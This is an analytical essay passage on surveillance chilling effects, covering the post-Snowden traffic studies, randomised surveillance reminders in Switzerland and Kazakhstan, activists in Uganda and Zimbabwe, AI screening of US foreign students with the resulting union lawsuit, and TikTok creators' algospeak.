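People who stop searching for something on Google may search for it elsewhere. Rosso, Nasir and Farhadloo (2020), in *Chilling effects and the stock market response to the Snowden revelations*, found that use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users, rose abruptly after June 2013. They took this as evidence that chilling effects exist. The share prices of the largest cybersecurity companies barely responded, so investors apparently did not expect demand for security products to surge.

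The rise in DuckDuckGo use is good evidence that some people acted on a belief about monitoring. A summer lull in searching would not lead people to a search engine known for privacy, although some may simply have first heard of DuckDuckGo in the coverage. The rise is weaker evidence that people held back. Someone who looks up dirty bombs on DuckDuckGo instead of Google is still researching the topic, but in Marthews and Tucker's data she looks the same as someone who gave up the search. Their 5% figure may therefore overstate how much people stopped looking for. The same problem applies to Wikipedia readers who found the information on another site, as Penney acknowledges.

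### What the readers believed

None of these counts measures what people believed. Wikipedia's figures record page loads rather than people, and Penney's data do not give the reader's country. A 10% fall could mean that one reader in ten stopped reading these articles entirely or that everyone skipped an occasional page. Some may have feared arrest, while others may have disliked the thought of a stranger seeing what they read.

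Penney, who had not yet developed his theory of conformity, leaned towards the second kind of motive, partly because he knew of nobody whom the authorities had punished for reading Wikipedia. His raters' answers fit this. They thought trouble with the government was unlikely, but said they would be more likely to avoid the topics if they knew it was watching. In the rule for speaking or staying silent, that looks more like *u*, the unease at being read, than *q* × *s*, the expected harm from being flagged. But the raters were answering a hypothetical question, and they were not the people whose page views he counted.

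The counts also can't show whether people understood the surveillance correctly, because each reader who avoids a page lowers its count by one whether or not her fears are accurate. Most people had presumably underestimated the surveillance before June 2013. Afterwards, a reader who thought the NSA might intercept her request for the "car bomb" page could have been right. Wikimedia's lawsuit alleged that the agency tapped the internet's main cables and searched the contents of nearly all international text communications. A reader who expected the authorities to come to her door was probably greatly overestimating the danger.

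Salzberg also argued in court that even if readers were frightened in June 2013, they might have been reacting to press errors or to other programmes, such as Britain's, rather than to the one Wikimedia was suing over. That would matter for deciding whether the programme caused the harm, but a mistaken belief about surveillance can reduce a page's readership just as a correct one can. Researchers would have to ask people what they believe to distinguish mistaken beliefs from correct ones, and would have to vary belief themselves to isolate its effect, as later experiments did with randomised reminders of surveillance.

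## Randomised reminders of surveillance in Switzerland and Kazakhstan

Researchers can test the effect of belief more directly by reminding a randomly chosen group of people about surveillance and not reminding the rest. Events such as the Boston bombing and the summer holidays then can't explain a difference between the groups, because they affect both equally.

Elizabeth Stoycheff, a communication researcher, tested a reminder of surveillance in an online survey of 255 American adults in January 2015, published in 2016. She showed 121 of them a notice three times. In it she promised to try to keep their answers confidential, but pointed out that the National Security Agency monitors citizens online and that she could do nothing about it. Everyone then saw an invented Facebook post about American airstrikes against Islamic State in Iraq and rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to like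 it, share it, comment on it or write their own post on the subject.

On average, the notice made no detectable difference. Stoycheff found an effect only when she considered whether people felt that most Americans disagreed with them about the airstrikes, and whether they thought surveillance was justified. Among people who had read the notice and approved of surveillance, those who felt outnumbered were less willing to speak. Quartz reported that knowing about government surveillance prompts people to censor themselves online, but didn't mention either condition.

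The notice may still have had a small average effect. Answers varied so much from person to person, and the groups were so small, that chance alone could easily produce a difference of 0.7 points in either direction, so Stoycheff would probably have missed a drop of 0.4. The pattern she did find is also uncertain, because it comes from dividing 255 people in three ways at once. Some of them had already read the notice when she asked whether surveillance was justified, and reading it could have changed their minds. Two studies published in 2026 had far more data.

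### Nineteen news stories in six weeks

In autumn 2023, Festic, Büchi and colleagues, in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, followed 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland for six weeks. Every three days, participants received a notification and a short news article on a sensitive subject, such as online dating or health apps. Both came in two versions, and participants saw one at random at each of the 19 prompts. One version, shown with a probability of 70%, mentioned dataveillance, the automated and continuous collection and analysis of the traces people leave online.

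For the prompt on abortion, one version of the article covered a new ban in some American states. The other described women deleting their period-tracking apps because they worried about how the data might be used under the ban. Participants thought the study was about reading news online. When the researchers later invited 33 of them to discussion groups, most had not noticed that there were two versions.

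After each article, participants rated from 1 to 5 how comfortable they would feel sharing their opinion on the subject online. The researchers also asked whether they felt comfortable searching for sensitive information about it, and asked those who did to run the search and paste in a link. For some subjects, the researchers added a personal question, such as whether participants had been vaccinated against Covid. They could answer yes, no, or that they did not feel comfortable answering online.

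Comfort with sharing opinions was 0.17 points lower after the dataveillance version. For comparison, women scored 0.36 points lower than men. The dataveillance version also multiplied the odds of searching by 0.87 and the odds of answering the personal question by 0.77, where the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A person who would otherwise search at 60% of the prompts would search at about 57%, and one who would otherwise answer 90% of the personal questions would answer about 87%.

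Festic and colleagues estimate that the effect on comfort with opinions varied between people, from about −0.50 to +0.17. If these effects follow a bell curve, roughly one person in six became more comfortable after reading about dataveillance. The researchers call this a "warming effect" and suggest that one reason is reactance, the urge to assert a threatened freedom. White and Zimbardo had looked for the same urge in 1975.

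### The same person on different days

These are within-person effects. Festic and colleagues compared each participant's answers after one version with the same participant's answers after the other, so it does not matter that some people are always more reserved than others. The evidence for a between-person effect was mixed. Participants who happened to receive more dataveillance articles over the six weeks were less comfortable searching overall than those who received fewer, but the differences for opinions and personal information could have been due to chance.

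Festic and colleagues conclude that people react mainly in the moment and that these reactions do not necessarily build up into lasting differences between people. But the experiment was poorly suited to finding such differences. Each prompt had a 70% chance of delivering a dataveillance article, so most participants received many of them, between 11 and 15, and the number varied little from person to person.

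The estimated difference in comfort with opinions between someone who received only dataveillance articles and someone who received none was −0.42. That is larger than the momentary, within-person effect, but the margin of error runs from about −0.9 to +0.1, so the lasting effect could be the same size as the momentary one, much larger, or zero.

### A very small change in feeling watched

In theory, the articles make people feel watched, and this feeling makes them hold back. To check the first step, Festic and colleagues asked participants at every prompt to rate their agreement, from 1 to 5, with four statements such as "My every move is watched online". The dataveillance articles raised the average rating by only 0.04. Articles on two topics, online grooming and household electricity use, did not raise it at all, and the researchers left these out of the main analysis.

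If the articles made people reluctant only by making them feel watched, a 0.04-point rise in that feeling would have to cause a 0.17-point drop in comfort. At that rate, a one-point rise would lower comfort by more than four points, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 5. The simple averages for feeling watched after the two versions (3.77 and 3.69) differ by 0.08, but even that would mean comfort drops about two points for each one-point rise.

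The four statements may have measured the wrong thing, because they covered a general belief that most participants already held and that one article could hardly change. Someone can be convinced that companies track her, forget about it while she looks up a symptom, and remember it when she reads about health apps. Her belief stays the same, but it affects her behaviour only when she remembers it.

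The articles may also have caused the reluctance without making people feel more watched, because the two versions differed in more than the mention of dataveillance. A woman who reads about the period-tracking apps learns of a particular danger in sharing information about abortion that she would not learn from reading about the ban alone. This raises *s*, the harm from a flag, in the rule for speaking or staying silent, but only for that subject, and she need not feel more watched in general. Some of the dataveillance articles may have been more unpleasant to read. Random assignment shows that the articles caused the reluctance, but it doesn't show how.

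### What people said and what they did

The result for sharing opinions was the clearest of the three but also the most hypothetical, because participants only said how comfortable they would feel posting an opinion. The search question required a real search, but participants who said they were uncomfortable also avoided the work of doing it. Declining to answer the personal question comes closest to real self-censorship, although participants were withholding their answers from a university rather than from the public.

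In the discussion groups, participants said they trusted the university, and some thought they held back more in everyday life. Festic and colleagues take this as a sign that the experiment underestimates chilling effects, which is plausible. Most participants were also not surprised when the researchers showed them their personal results. This is weaker support, because a typical participant had seen the ordinary version only about five times, so any one person's result was largely due to chance.

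### A reminder in Kazakhstan

People in Kazakhstan have more reason than people in Switzerland to fear the consequences of what they say. In January 2022, mass protests against corruption and inequality ended in fighting with the military, hundreds of deaths and thousands of arrests. The government blocks websites, cracks down on tools for getting round the blocks, and requires people to register their SIM cards with an ID.

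Kazakhstan has also intercepted encrypted traffic. Normally an internet provider can see which website a customer visits but not what she reads or writes there. Her browser checks the site's certificate, a digital proof of identity signed by an authority that the browser trusts. In 2019 Kazakhstan became the first country to make people install its own root certificate, which made their browsers also accept certificates signed by the government. A provider could then pose as the website, decrypt the traffic, read it and pass it on.

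The real interception was narrower than this suggests and lasted about three weeks. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Kazakhstan’s move to control internet prompts censorship, surveillance concerns* reports that a state-controlled provider required at least some subscribers to accept it when they used particular sites, including social media, email and Google News. But the practice extended beyond this. OONI's *Kazakhstan*, by researchers who measure internet censorship, describes 19 providers that used the same certificate to intercept traffic.

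Karpa (2026) surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023 for *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*. He told all of them that he would ask for their opinions on economic and political issues and keep their answers confidential. One group read nothing more. A second group also read that the government might get information about their online activity directly from their internet provider. A third group instead read that encryption made it completely impossible to track their data.

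The reminder was true but incomplete. If the survey used ordinary web encryption, the authorities could probably have found out that someone had visited the site, but not how she had answered. All three groups lived under the same surveillance, so any difference between them beyond chance came from the text they read.

Karpa then asked whether certain things were generally justified. Three of the questions were politically sensitive and one was harmless. People could answer "Justified", "Not justified" or "Prefer not to answer", and he counted the last as self-censorship.

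| Question | Declined to answer, no extra text | Change with reminder of surveillance | Change with promise of encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking part in protests for political change | 28.5% | +4.2 points | +1.1 points |
| Helping Russia avoid Western sanctions | 31.7% | +2.5 points | −1.0 point |
| Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 31.8% | +3.1 points | +0.7 points |
| Working more than 50 hours a week | 21.7% | −0.4 points | −2.1 points |

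Across the three sensitive questions, the reminder raised the share of people who declined to answer by 3.3 percentage points, from about 31% to 34%. Of the three individual results, only the one for the protest question is clearly distinguishable from chance. The reminder had no detectable effect on the harmless question, so it did not just make people wary of the whole survey.

Karpa's margin of error is probably too narrow. He seems to have treated the 15,075 answers as independent, although each person gave three of them and someone who declines one political question is likely to decline the next. Even in the worst case, where everyone either answered all three questions or declined all three, the average effect would still just pass the usual test of statistical significance.

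The share of people who called the invasion unjustified fell from 43.3% to 39.2% with the reminder, while the share who called it justified rose by less than a point. Among people who gave an opinion, 63% were against the invasion without the reminder and 60% with it, a difference that could appear even if nobody had changed their mind.

Some people may also have given a safe answer instead of declining, as many of White and Zimbardo's participants probably did. Karpa's measure cannot detect this. He had planned a list experiment, in which people say how many statements on a list they agree with but not which ones, so that they can be honest without exposing themselves. He left it out of the published analysis.

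### Who fell silent

Almost all of the effect came from the third of respondents who followed at least one foreign news source. The reminder made them 6.1 percentage points more likely to decline to answer a sensitive question, compared with 0.9 points for everyone else, which is indistinguishable from zero. Karpa argues that people who follow foreign news have a better idea of which opinions are dangerous, and so see the risk more quickly when someone mentions surveillance.

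Karpa's summary of the study, *Surveillance Silences the Informed*, ends with the incorrect claim "The people who know the most say the least." Without the reminder, followers of foreign news were about 14 points less likely to decline than comparable people who followed only domestic news. The reminder made them 6 points more likely to decline, which still left them the more outspoken group, as Karpa acknowledges in the paper.

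Another possible explanation he mentions is that, among people who follow only domestic news, those who were afraid were already silent before they read the reminder. This group declined more questions to begin with. The experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from a difference in knowledge.

The people who followed foreign news were not necessarily well informed either. Karpa counted Russian, Turkish and Chinese outlets as well as Western ones, and only about a third of the Russian channels that people named were openly opposed to the Russian government. Higher education, which should also make people better informed, made no significant difference to the effect. Karpa developed the hypotheses about news and education after registering a different plan for the analysis. The wider margin of error also matters more here, and could make the gap between 6.1 and 0.9 statistically insignificant.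 The finding needs to be replicated before anyone bases a theory of dictatorship on it.

### Why the promise of encryption failed

People who read that encryption protected their data declined about as often as people who read nothing extra. The difference was 0.3 points, opposite to the expected direction. Karpa suggests the reason is loss aversion, with people reacting more strongly to losing privacy than to gaining it.

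This explanation assumes that the two messages were equally strong, which he doubts. Everyone had already read that their answers would remain confidential. The promise of encryption more or less repeated this, while the reminder of surveillance undermined it.

The promise may also have been hard to believe. Karpa notes in his summary that it was probably less credible in a country whose government has intercepted encrypted traffic. The survey paid people 700 tenge, about $1.50, through their phone numbers, which in Kazakhstan are linked to IDs. Anyone who knew this in advance had good reason to doubt that they were untraceable.

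Under the rule, a promise helps only if it lowers *q*, a person's own estimate of the chance of being flagged. The randomised response technique from the smoking studies has an advantage over encryption here, because people can see for themselves that chance hides their answer instead of having to take a stranger's word that it is hidden. Merely mentioning tracking may also have worried some people who had not been thinking about it.

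There was also a limit to how much even a perfect promise could have reduced refusals. More than a fifth of people declined the question about working hours, presumably because they had no opinion or did not care to give one. If the same share would have declined any question, fear can account for only about 9 percentage points of the 31% refusal rate on the sensitive ones.

Karpa concludes that privacy technology is no solution to growing surveillance. His experiment is weak evidence for such a broad claim, because he tested only one sentence about encryption. Participants had no chance to use an encrypted service for a few months and find that nothing bad happened.

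### Whether the effect lasts

Telling people about surveillance does not always make them more cautious. Stubenvoll and Binder (2024) ran an experiment with 500 students in Austria, most of them women. Some watched a video with facts about data collection, others watched one that also taught them how to protect themselves, and the rest watched no video. Neither video significantly affected what the students did, and those who had learned only the facts reported holding back less over time.

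Stubenvoll and Binder had perhaps 170 people in each of three groups, so they could easily have missed an effect as small as the Swiss one. The decline in holding back may have occurred because the facts reassured students who had imagined something worse. The Swiss article on period-tracking apps, by contrast, described women frightened enough to delete them. Daoust-Braun, Festic and Latzer (2026), in *The Role of Digital Communication Needs and Norms for Dataveillance-Related Self-Inhibition*, also read the Austrian result as a sign that factual knowledge can reduce chilling effects, at least on political topics. If so, what people learn about surveillance matters more than whether someone mentions it.

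Büchi, Festic and Latzer had predicted in 2022 that chilling effects would accumulate. In their theory, each reminder makes people a little less comfortable, and the next one arrives before they have fully recovered. The effects could also fade, if people become so used to reminders that they stop reacting.

Odermatt, Kappeler and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Dynamics of Chilling Effects of Dataveillance*, looked for changes over the six weeks of the Swiss experiment. The average sense of being watched rose from 3.53 at the first prompt to 3.80 at the last. Comfort with disclosing personal information fell slightly, as the theory of chilling effects predicts. But comfort with sharing opinions rose from 2.45 to 2.88, more than twice the drop that an article about dataveillance caused.

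Odermatt and colleagues suggest that comfort with opinions recovers quickly after each reminder. Participants may also have got used to the questions and come to trust the researchers. No group went six weeks without reminders, so it is impossible to say how much of either trend the articles caused. Even on days with an ordinary article, participants had to say whether someone was watching their every move online, which is itself a reminder.

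If participants became habituated, the gap between the answers after the two versions would shrink over time. Festic and colleagues give only one average gap for the whole period, so their results do not show whether the last article had as much effect as the first. Preibusch's data from 2013, in which changes in behaviour soon faded, are still some of the better evidence on habituation, although they concern one big news story rather than a series of small ones. Karpa asked his questions right after the reminder, so the 3.3-point effect he found may have been gone by the evening.

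### How much one reminder does

Measured in standard deviations, which allow comparison across different scales, the Swiss effect on comfort with opinions was about 0.13 and the average effect in Kazakhstan was about 0.07. White and Zimbardo's threat to send a videotape to the FBI changed what people said about marijuana by about 0.7, five to ten times as much. They told people exactly who would see the tape, and the subject was an illegal drug. The newer reminders mentioned only a general possibility of surveillance, which most participants already knew about.

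The effect may also depend on who is watching. A survey of 415 people for *Development and validation of the chilling effects in media scale* (2026) suggests that corporate and government surveillance chill people in partly different ways. Karpa's reminder was about a government, while the Swiss study was about both companies and states, so the two effects need not match.

Neither figure is the total effect of believing in surveillance, because a reminder can change only the behaviour of people who are not already holding back for the same reason. A woman in Karpa's comparison group who had kept her political opinions to herself since January 2022 would probably have declined to answer without any reminder, and he would have counted her in the 31%. Measuring the total effect would require a comparison group who believed that nobody was watching, and such people are hard to find in either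 country.

Surveys that ask people directly give much larger numbers. In a 2020 survey that Festic and colleagues cite, 20% to 45% of Swiss internet users said they held back, depending on the activity. Daoust-Braun and colleagues surveyed 898 Swiss users and found that those who noticed dataveillance more also reported holding back more. The link was no weaker among people who strongly needed to be online or whose friends expected them to be. But people who are cautious for other reasons may also pay more attention to news about surveillance, and a single survey cannot show whether the noticing or the holding back came first.

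Both experiments also relied on people who had agreed to take part in online research, which the most fearful may well have avoided. The researchers asked every question directly, so they could count how often people chose "Prefer not to answer". There is no similar record when someone stays away from a meeting or stops calling a friend because she thinks the authorities are keeping track.

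## Meeting, organising and protesting under suspected surveillance

For *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights*, Murray, Fussey and colleagues (2023) interviewed 32 people in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe to find out how suspected surveillance affects whom people meet and organise with. They chose people who had experienced direct government surveillance or strongly suspected it, including opposition party members, human rights defenders, civil society leaders and journalists.

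### Informers and telephones in Uganda and Zimbabwe

The interviewees believed the state listened to their phones and read their posts, and some thought agents followed them. But suspicion of informers did the most to destroy trust. One Zimbabwean activist said intelligence agents used to enrol at universities and join student groups, whose plans then leaked. Another said informers were usually friends, colleagues or fellow activists of the people they reported on.

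These beliefs changed how people organised. Some changed their phone numbers often and ignored calls from private numbers. A Ugandan said that "you cannot organize on phones" because people assume the state has infiltrated the network. A Zimbabwean wanted a "chain of trust" before mobilising anyone. Another gave up on big demonstrations and held small ones with trusted friends, because someone in a larger group might expose the organisers.

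Other people also began to avoid the activists. One Ugandan said even embassies kept contact to a minimum, for fear of putting someone at risk. Another interviewee avoided politically active people on social media so they wouldn't be taken for one of them.

A few found indirect ways to speak out. A Ugandan who appeared on television had begun to speak "in parables" after station owners asked him to tone down his criticism. A well-known Zimbabwean said that about a third of his tweets came from people who were afraid to raise the subject themselves.

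Much of this fear was realistic. Opponents of the government in Zimbabwe face detention, torture and forced disappearance, and one Ugandan asked himself before posting whether it was worth going back to prison for. Most of the interviewees probably believed they were being watched and were also under surveillance that could detect what they did, so their accounts can't show how much a mistaken belief alone would change behaviour.

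The interviews also can't show how common such changes are, because Murray and colleagues selected people who were already under surveillance or thought they were. People who had left politics altogether out of fear were unlikely to be in the sample. Although the researchers want their findings to inform decisions about AI, their interviewees mostly described informers, phones and social media. Murray and colleagues think the effect of one technique can't tenably be separated from the effects of the rest.

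### How suspicion shrinks a group

Simple arithmetic shows why an organiser might turn to a few trusted friends. Suppose she thinks that each person she could invite has a chance *p* of being an informer, independently of the others. The chance that a group of *n* invited people includes at least one informer is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If the chance *p* that any one person is an informer is 2%, the chance that a group includes at least one is about 10% for five people and 64% for fifty. An organiser who will accept a risk of no more than 10% can invite five people. If she thought *p* was 0.5%, she could invite 21. Her limit depends on what she believes, so it is the same even if there are no informers.

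Recruiting through a chain of trust lowers *p* for each recruit, but it excludes anyone no member already knows. A movement that wants thousands of strangers to join a protest can hardly recruit this way.

People suspected of informing also find it very hard to prove their loyalty, because a loyal colleague behaves much like an informer who has not yet reported anything. The precautions people take against surveillance can make them look guilty. After hearing that the state was watching fellow activists, one Zimbabwean activist became so anxious that he would leave friends at a bar without saying goodbye, and they may well have wondered where he was going.

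People who stop using their phones for fear of surveillance have to meet in person, where they are more exposed to informers. If they fear informers too, they have no comfortable way to plan anything.

A small demonstration also protects its participants less than a large one. Police can identify twenty marchers much more easily than everyone in a crowd of 5,000, so each person who stays at home increases the risk for those who go. Facial recognition may weaken the protection a large crowd gives.

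Milder threats can also isolate a group. Murray and colleagues cite research on British anti-fracking protests in which police contacted landowners who had let protesters camp on their land, and the landowners then withdrew their support.

### AI screening of foreign students in the United States

On 6 March 2025 the news site Axios reported that the US State Department had begun "Catch and Revoke", a programme that included AI-assisted reviews of the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students. The following month, NBC News reported that a task force at the Department of Homeland Security was using data tools to search the social media histories of an estimated 1.5 million foreign students for reasons to revoke their visas.

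The United Auto Workers (UAW), which represents many graduate students, is suing the government together with two other unions. UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) collects these reports along with official documents. In one, a cable of 25 March 2025, officials ordered consular officers to refer certain student visa applicants for a mandatory social media check, and warned of posts showing "a hostile attitude" towards American culture, including the government. In another, a purchasing document, the immigration enforcement agency ICE wrote that software from the company Penlink could find patterns and link people in ways that manual searches could not.

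These sources show that the government had powerful tools and used AI in its reviews, but they contain much less evidence about which decisions, if any, the AI made. The best evidence on how officials chose people for arrest comes from a 2025 trial in Massachusetts, *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*, and it mainly concerns human analysts.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarised that evidence in *Stanford Daily Publishing Corporation v. Rubio* (2026). ICE's investigative branch set up a "Tiger Team" to review about 5,000 names. Most came from Canary Mission, a website that lists people it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews. The team wrote reports on fewer than 5% of them, or fewer than 250 people, and senior officials passed the reports to the State Department.

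Agents arrested students and permanent residents, including Mahmoud Khalil and Rümeysa Öztürk. Officials justified the arrests by citing protests, associations with pro-Palestinian groups, social media posts and opinion articles. None of the reports on these students relied on allegations of violence or material support for terrorist groups.

The government publicised its intentions but disclosed little about its methods. In April 2025 US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which decides on work permits and green cards, wrote that "EVERYONE should be on notice" and that its social media vetting "never stops". Secretary of State Marco Rubio refused to explain how officials identified people, "because obviously we're looking for more people." In October the State Department revoked six visas over comments about the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk and published examples of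 the posts.

A student who read all this could easily conclude that software was checking everything she wrote. Citizenship and Immigration Services reported 12,502 individual social media checks in the 2025 fiscal year. That figure excludes the State Department's reviews, so her actual risk can't be calculated from it, but it is much smaller than it would be if everyone were being watched.

More accurate software would not necessarily reassure a foreign student who criticises Israel. Unlike the girl with the maths homework, who feared a false alarm, she has reason to fear being correctly identified, because officials were looking for lawful opinions like hers. She also could not be sure which opinions they meant. The senior consular official who drafted recommendations for Rubio testified that he had never received guidance on what counted as antisemitism.

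### What union members gave up

The UAW surveyed its members about the monitoring, and more than 1,000 replied. It asked further questions only of the 770 who already knew about the monitoring.

| Members who knew of the monitoring | Number | Changed their social media activity because of it |
|---|---|---|
| All | 770 | 471 (61%) |
| Noncitizens | 257 | 217 (84%) |
| Noncitizens on F or J (student and exchange) visas | 222 | 193 (87%) |
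| Everyone who did not report being a noncitizen | 513 | 254 (50%) |

The last row is the total minus the noncitizens. Most of the people in that row were presumably citizens, whom the government could not deport. Of the 453 members who feared immigration scrutiny of themselves or people close to them, 275 were worried about international students they knew, so *s* in the rule for speaking or staying silent can include harm to a friend.

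Many of the changes affected whom people associated with. Of the 770, 287 reduced their involvement with an account, group, campaign or hashtag, and 313 became less willing, or otherwise changed how willing they were, to appear in photos or videos. One student unfollowed people who were posting updates from Gaza and removed her likes from every tweet about Palestine.

Dozens of members also reduced their union activities. Many said they would no longer attend rallies or union-led protests, or would hide their identity if they did. Some stayed out of group chats or kept their names off minutes and public statements, and one gave up a leadership role. According to the UAW, some supporters did not vote in a union election because they feared surveillance.

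This evidence comes from one side of a lawsuit, and the most worried members may have been the most likely to answer, in a union with about 120,000 members in higher education alone. The 61% excludes respondents who had not heard of the monitoring; including them lowers the figure to 47% at most. "Dozens" is a small part of 770, so the survey is much stronger evidence that members withdrew from social media than that they withdrew from meetings and marches. Attendance records from before and after March 2025 would be stronger evidence.

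Twenty-seven members made a private account public. Of these, 22 did it because they thought the government might otherwise act against them, and 26 had also restricted access to what they said online. An observer might mistake going public for confidence. The unions object to a rule that makes people renewing visas open their profiles to officials.

### Fear of the software and fear of arrest

The UAW's survey can't show how much of this was due to fear of AI, because it defined the monitoring as government surveillance of social media for certain opinions and did not mention AI. The timing can't separate fear of AI from fear of arrest either, since the first arrests came within days of the Axios report and President Trump promised "many to come" on 10 March.

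The two fears also strengthen each other. News of an AI system mainly raises *q*, a student's estimate of the chance that officials will notice her, because software can read far more posts than people can. News of an arrest mainly raises *s*, because she learns that a flag may lead to detention. The table uses made-up numbers for a student who values attending a rally at 10.

| What she has heard about | *q* | *s* | Expected loss | What she does |
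|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1% | 100 | 0.1 | Attends |
| AI screening only | 2% | 100 | 2 | Attends |
| Arrests only | 0.1% | 5,000 | 5 | Attends |
| Both | 2% | 5,000 | 100 | Stays at home |

Neither piece of news alone would have kept her away, so it makes no sense to ask what share of her decision was due to AI. In reality, arrests probably raise *q* as well, because they show that officials act on what they find. Researchers could measure each effect by randomly assigning people to hear about the software, the arrests, both or neither.

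The arrests were probably essential in this case. Visa applicants had faced questions about their social media before 2025, but few could name a student whom agents had detained over an opinion article. Öztürk had co-written one for the student newspaper at Tufts University. An immigration judge later found that the government had no legal grounds to deport her, but she had already spent time in detention.

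### Does AI make the chill larger?

Penney and the security technologist Bruce Schneier expect AI to greatly increase chilling effects. In *AI Surveillance and Social Progress*, a July 2026 essay on the blog Schneier on Security, they argue that surveillance, personalisation, uncertainty and authority each make people more compliant, and that the effects add up. AI can combine all four. It can analyse the content of everyone's messages, which once required human analysts, and link each offence to a named person.

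One example is Lao Duan, a Chinese man who lost his job and could not repay his loans. When he visited Beijing, cameras recognised him at a junction, and a large billboard showed his face, name and ID number with a message that he was untrustworthy.

Penney and Schneier worry most about AI's effect on slow social change. Same-sex relationships and marijuana use were once illegal and widely condemned. Some people had these relationships or used marijuana anyway, others came to see nothing wrong with it, and eventually the law changed. Penney and Schneier argue that if AI stops people from experimenting, such progress "becomes impossible".

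AI makes it cheap to watch many more people, but it is less clear that fear grows at the same rate. Many Ugandan activists already assumed that the state had infiltrated the phone network, and better software can hardly raise the suspicions of someone who thinks the state hears everything. AI should increase fear more among people who had felt safe because nobody had time to read their posts.

In their essay, Penney and Schneier imagine a system that informs people of each offence and fines them immediately. This is in tension with Penney's theory that uncertainty about who is watching and what the rules are makes people conform. The system would make punishment more certain, but it would also remove much of that uncertainty.

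Penney and Schneier's claim about social progress is also too strong. American police raided gay bars and the FBI kept files on early gay-rights groups, yet the movement grew. They could reply that the FBI's paper index cards were primitive compared with AI, but that is a reason to expect slower progress rather than none.

Fear does not always make people withdraw, either. Mak and colleagues found that fearful opponents of the government in Hong Kong became more engaged. One possible reason is that repression can raise *b*, the value a person puts on speaking, as well as the expected cost. People may also move to channels they consider safer. Or engagement may partly cause the fear, since an organiser has more to fear than someone who stays at home.

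UAW's survey found a milder version of the same pattern. Some members, especially US citizens, said the monitoring had made them more active in the union. Citizens could be as angry as their foreign colleagues but faced much less personal risk. If citizens replace noncitizens at a rally, attendance may hardly change, but the people with most at stake will be missing.

The Hong Kong result is also compatible with Murray and colleagues' interviews in Uganda and Zimbabwe. The interviewees remained politically active even as their groups shrank and acquaintances avoided them. A government can isolate its committed opponents without silencing them. To test Penney and Schneier's prediction, researchers would therefore have to follow both activists and the less committed people who might have joined them.

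### Fear as an injury in American courts

People who sue over surveillance in a US federal court must first show standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy. The Supreme Court has long doubted that fear of surveillance alone meets this requirement.

In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), political activists challenged the US Army's collection of information about civilian protests. They objected to the existence of the system and did not claim that the Army had used the information against them. The Court ruled against them five to four, holding that a "subjective 'chill'" was no substitute for a specific harm or the threat of one.

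*Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) set a test for future harm that is hard to meet when the surveillance is secret. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups believed that the National Security Agency was likely to intercept their calls to contacts abroad, and some had travelled to speak to people in person. Five justices held that the interception had to be "certainly impending", and that the plaintiffs could not create an injury by spending money to avoid something they merely feared. The ruling came in late February, just over three months before Snowden's first disclosures.

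The Court has been more sympathetic when an organisation could point to actual reprisals. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), it ruled that the civil rights organisation did not have to give the state its membership lists. Members whose names had become public had lost jobs and faced threats. By this reasoning, known arrests should help people who sue over a chilling effect, even though the arrests make it harder to isolate the effect of AI.

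Recent rulings on social media surveillance have been mixed. In June 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a challenge by two documentary film organisations to a rule that visa applicants must disclose their social media accounts. Bloomberg Law's *DC Circuit Nixes Suit Over Social Media Review for Visa Seekers* (2025) reports that the organisations had not shown that winning the case would remedy any injury the rule may have caused them.

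The professors in the Massachusetts case won in September 2025. After a nine-day trial, the judge found that officials had acted together "intentionally to chill" the speech and peaceful assembly of noncitizens. Stanford's student newspaper and an anonymous foreign student won in August 2026. The California court, which had already rejected the government's argument that they lacked standing, held that the government could not constitutionally use two immigration provisions to punish protected speech.

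The unions' case is more directly about surveillance. Law360 reported that the government argued they, too, lacked standing. In a brief published by the digital-rights group EFF (2026), the unions respond that their members suffered four kinds of injury: discrimination against their opinions, coercive threats, forced disclosure of social media accounts, and the loss of speech they have a right to hear. Only the last depends mainly on other people's silence. The unions also say they were harmed directly, because members withdrew and the unions had to spend resources dealing with the consequences.

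On 1 October 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, he ruled that the unions had standing both for their own injuries and on behalf of their members. Femia (2026), one of the unions' lawyers, called the decision "a win for free speech" in *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration’s Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward*.

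A judge generally takes a complaint's factual claims as true at this early stage, so the ruling does not establish that the programme works as the unions describe or that it caused their members to withdraw. The unions still have to prove their case, and the government can dispute the survey.

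## Content moderation on TikTok, Facebook and Nextdoor

The foreign students in the UAW's survey feared that one flagged post could get them deported. Most people who post on TikTok or Facebook risk much less. Software may delete their posts or show them to fewer people. But because it checks their posts all the time and they see some of the results, they form detailed beliefs about how it works.

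In June and July 2022, 19 TikTok creators, most of them American, told interviewers how they believed the platform moderated their videos. All of them used algospeak, altered words meant to get past moderation software, such as "seggs" for sex, "le$bean" for lesbian and "unalive" for kill. They were certain that software checked each video before it appeared, and most thought it searched captions, hashtags and on-screen text for keywords. Some thought it also analyzed the audio, so one sex educator whispered words like "vulva". Others wrote "fake body" in the caption so that the software wouldn't classify a person in a bikini as nude.

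The creators were right that TikTok runs every video through automated checks and sends possible violations to human reviewers. But the creators had to guess which words mattered, and they disagreed. One who spoke openly about abortion was surprised that others disguised the word.

Nine of the 19 had learned by trial and error, which can easily mislead. One creator said TikTok suppressed a video on LGBTQ issues ten times and let it through on the eleventh, after she had added a lot of algospeak. The altered words may have made the difference, but creators can also credit a change that had no effect. If the software passed half of such videos at random, half of the creators who changed a word and tried again would succeed, and they would credit the new word. If they then always disguised the original word, they would never find out whether the plain version would have passed.

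Algospeak is a mild form of self-censorship, because the audience usually still gets the message. More is lost when a creator drops a word or a subject altogether. One creator, for example, began to replace words with gestures. The interviews can't show how often creators drop words or subjects, because the researchers found the creators by searching for algospeak.

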